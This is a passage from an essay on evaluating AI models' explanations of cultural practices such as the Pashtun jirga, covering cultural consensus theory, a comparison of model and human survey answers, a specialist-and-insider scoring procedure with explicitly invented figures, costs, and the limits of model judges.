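An anthropologist who asks villagers which illnesses are contagious may not know which answers the village considers right. In 1986, A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder published cultural consensus theory, a way to estimate those answers using only the pattern of agreement among the informants.

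The simplest version uses true-or-false questions. It assumes that each informant either knows the group's answer or tosses a coin. The probability that an informant knows it is called their competence, *d*. If both of two informants know the answer, they are certain to match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match half the time. So the share of questions on which they match, *m*, should be about

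*m* = *d*₁*d*₂ + (1 − *d*₁*d*₂) ÷ 2

which rearranges to

*d*₁*d*₂ = 2*m* − 1

If two informants match on 82 percent of the questions, the product of their competences is 2 × 0.82 − 1, or 0.64. Each might have a competence of 0.8, or one might know all the answers and the other only 64 percent of them. A third informant's answers can show which is right. If she matches each of them on 70 percent of the questions, the product of her competence and each of theirs is 0.4. The first two must then be equally competent, at 0.8 each, and her competence is 0.5. The researcher can work this out without knowing any of the correct answers, and can then give the more competent informants more weight when estimating them.

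The method also shows when no shared answer exists. Suppose an elder who defends giving girls in marriage to end feuds and a campaigner who opposes it give the same answer to only 30 percent of the questions. The calculated product of their competences is −0.4, which is impossible because competences are probabilities and can't be negative. Unless this is chance, they aren't working from the same set of answers. With many informants, researchers use factor analysis to check whether a single pattern accounts for most of the agreement. A common rule of thumb is that the first factor should be at least three times as large as the second.

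"Competence" is a misleading term, because it measures only agreement with the group. Samar Minallah, who campaigned against the practice, knows the custom very well but could get a low score in a village that accepts it. It helps to ask people what they think and, separately, what most people around them would say. The theory also assumes that informants answer independently, which they won't do if the village headman is in the room. A group can also agree on something false. Harris's farmers in Kerala, for example, would probably have scored high for saying that male calves are weak.

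Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used a version of the theory to compare models with people in ten countries. They put the World Values Survey questions to ten models in six ways, giving 60 artificial respondents per country. For each of 12 topics, they averaged the results separately for five ethnically diverse countries and five more uniform ones. In 18 of these 24 comparisons, the models' answers agreed with each other more than the people's did. On science and technology, the models' shared answer matched the people's on fewer than half of the questions, so agreement among models is poor evidence that an answer is right.

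The extra agreement is partly a result of the design. Five of the ten models belong to one family, Qwen, and would probably agree about anything. The survey also asks about topics, such as happiness, that may have no shared answer. And Pothugunta and Lalor ignore the minus sign when they calculate competence, so a person who consistently disagreed with everyone else could count as highly competent.

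### Scoring one explanation

None of these methods can grade a paragraph about the jirga, but parts of them can be combined into a procedure that does. Here is an invented answer with several faults:

"The jirga is a council of elders that settles disputes among the Pashtuns. It decides unanimously. After a killing, it ends the feud by giving a girl from the killer's family in marriage to the victim's family. Pashtuns accept this custom, and the girls regard it as their duty."

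The first step is to split the answer into claims, each of which could be false while the others are true. The answer's last sentence contains two. Each claim has to keep words such as "some" and "according to", because "some Pashtuns accept this custom" is a different claim from "Pashtuns accept this custom".

Three specialists then mark each claim, working separately and citing a source for every mark. They mark a claim "supported" if there is good evidence for it, "disputed" if specialists disagree about it, "contradicted" if the evidence is against it, and "without evidence" if nobody has good evidence either way. Keeping "contradicted" separate from "without evidence" avoids the mistake in the retracted paper. All the figures from here to the end of the procedure are invented.

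| Claim | Marks from three specialists (invented) |
|---|---|
| A jirga settles disputes among Pashtuns. | 3 supported |
| Its members are elders. | 1 supported, 2 disputed |
| It decides unanimously. | 2 supported, 1 disputed |
| It ends feuds after killings by giving a girl in marriage. | 1 supported, 2 contradicted |
| Pashtuns accept this custom. | 3 contradicted |
| The girls regard it as their duty. | 3 without evidence |

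Two specialists contradict the fourth claim because it makes an occasional settlement sound like the standard one. The third takes it to mean only that such settlements happen. Disagreements like this are useful because ordinary readers will also interpret the sentence in both ways.

Seven of the 18 marks, or 39 percent, are "supported". That percentage is a poor way to grade the explanation, because a writer could raise it by adding uncontested facts, such as that Afghanistan borders Pakistan. It is better to report all four counts and correct every claim that most of the specialists contradict. A disputed claim is a fault only if the answer presents it as settled.

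Marking an answer's claims doesn't show what the answer leaves out. So each specialist, before reading the answer, lists up to five things that an outsider needs to know to avoid a seriously wrong idea of the practice. If they read the answer first, they would tend to think only about the topics it raises. Suppose at least two of them name each of these four points: most cases concern land, water and debts; many people find the jirga quicker than the courts; women seldom take part; and many Pashtuns condemn giving girls in marriage. The invented answer contains none of them. The 72-word answer offered earlier as an alternative to OpenAI's contains all but the point about land, water and debts.

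Next, 20 Pashtuns read the answer and say whether it describes the jirga as they know it. They should include men and women, people from the hills and the plains, and defenders and opponents of the institution. Suppose 12 say yes, nine of the ten men and three of the ten women. Reporting only "60 percent" would hide the gap between men and women, which is the most important result. Their recognition is good evidence about reasons and meanings, where Smith wanted believers to have a veto, but an answer they recognise can still be wrong about the courts. The question should be whether they recognise the account, not whether they like it, since Wu and Piper's readers liked GPT-4o's morals better than people's.

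The last step is to test whether readers have learned anything from the explanation. The anthropologist Ward Goodenough wrote in 1957 that a society's culture is what you would have to know or believe to behave acceptably among its members. If an explanation conveys some of that, outsiders who read it should be better at predicting how insiders will judge cases it doesn't mention. For example, they might be asked to predict whether insiders would want a victim's family to accept land from the killer's family instead of a girl.

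Suppose the 20 Pashtuns judge 15 new cases, largely agree on 12 and split on three. Then 300 outsiders, randomly assigned to three groups of 100, each read one passage and predict the majority's judgement in those 12 cases.

| Who predicts | Correct predictions (invented) |
|---|---|
| Outsiders who read about Pashtun farming | 58% |
| Outsiders who read the faulty answer | 55% |
| Outsiders who read the 72-word answer | 68% |
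| Each Pashtun, predicting the other 19 | 76% |

Readers of the farming passage got no explanation, so their score is the baseline, and the Pashtuns' own score is a realistic maximum. The 72-word answer closed 10 points of the 18-point gap between those scores. The faulty answer seems to have lowered its readers' score slightly, but a three-point difference could easily be chance in groups of this size. The result also depends on the choice of cases, so a second set would be a useful check.

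For the divided cases, the outsiders predict how many of the 20 Pashtuns will say yes. Suppose 11 say a jirga should hear murder cases, while readers of the faulty answer guess 17 on average and readers of the 72-word answer guess 13. An answer that makes a people seem unanimous would do badly on this test even if every reader found it clear and helpful.

The last two steps need living insiders. For the kamikaze pilots, a researcher could take letters and diaries that the explanation didn't draw on and ask readers which of two sentences a pilot wrote. This would test the explanation only for pilots who left writings. No one can check a prediction about what a particular Indian widow thought in 1821, but the specialists can still mark the claims, and they would mark many of those about her motives "without evidence".

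### Cost, disagreement and automatic judges

Suppose the three specialists work three hours each at $100 an hour, the 20 insiders one hour each at $30, and the 300 readers 15 minutes each at $16 an hour. Comparing the two answers would cost $900 + $600 + $1,200, or $2,700. Doing the same for 200 practices would cost $540,000, which a large AI developer could afford. It couldn't do this for every answer its model gives, and some subjects have too few specialists. For example, few scholars can read sixteenth-century Nahuatl.

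In a small field, three specialists may be a professor and two former students, so their agreement would be weak evidence. It is better to choose specialists known to disagree, such as Benesch and Etzrodt on the samurai code. Each could mark a claim and then say how most of their colleagues would mark it. If Etzrodt rejected the claim that bushido is a modern invention but thought most colleagues would support it, the AI could report both the common view and the objection, rather than average the marks into a compromise that neither scholar holds.

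Specialists make mistakes too, as Ohnuki-Tierney did about the pilots' ranks, so each mark needs a source that someone who isn't a professor can check. Each mark also needs a date, because new evidence, such as DNA from the skulls in Mexico City, could later show that an answer marked correct in 2026 is wrong.

Developers will want to use models as judges because models are cheap. Gao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with historians on 50 answers. The best judge, DeepSeek-R1, had a correlation of 0.77 with the historians' marks. That is probably good enough for comparing models over hundreds of questions, but not for deciding whether one paragraph about widow burning is fair. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the 18 models tested, so it marked its own answers.

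A judge model is most useful when it only has to match texts. It can check a new answer against the specialists' list of marked claims and omissions, and send any claim that isn't on the list to a person. If it has to decide whether the samurai code is ancient, it will rely on much the same popular accounts as the model it is judging. The developer should test the judge separately on disputed claims, since good performance on easy facts could hide many errors there.

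### When communities judge accounts of themselves

Some researchers have asked communities to judge what models write about them. In a 2023 study by Vinitha Gadiraju and colleagues, 56 people with disabilities met in 19 focus groups, questioned a chatbot about disability and marked up its answers. They seldom called an answer plainly offensive and objected more to subtle stereotypes, such as portraying disabled people as existing mainly to inspire others. A specialist who checks one claim at a time could miss these stereotypes, because every sentence in such an answer may be true.

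In 2014, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans described another test of understanding, which they called the Imitation Game. A judge from a group exchanges written questions with a real member and with an outsider pretending to be one, then has to say which is which. They tried it with active Christians and secular students, and with blind and sighted people, among others. Blind people passed as sighted much more easily than sighted people passed as blind, presumably because blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about what they see.

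The Imitation Game would be a poor test for models because they are good mimics. It also favours whoever sounds most typical, so an outsider who had learned only the standard Pashtun view of honour might pass, while a Pashtun with unusual opinions might fail.

Neither study measured whether outsiders understood a community better after reading about it, so there is less experience with the prediction step than with the insiders' ratings. Both methods depend on who recruits the insiders. If an association of elders chose the 20 Pashtuns, the answer that says everyone accepts the custom might score very well.
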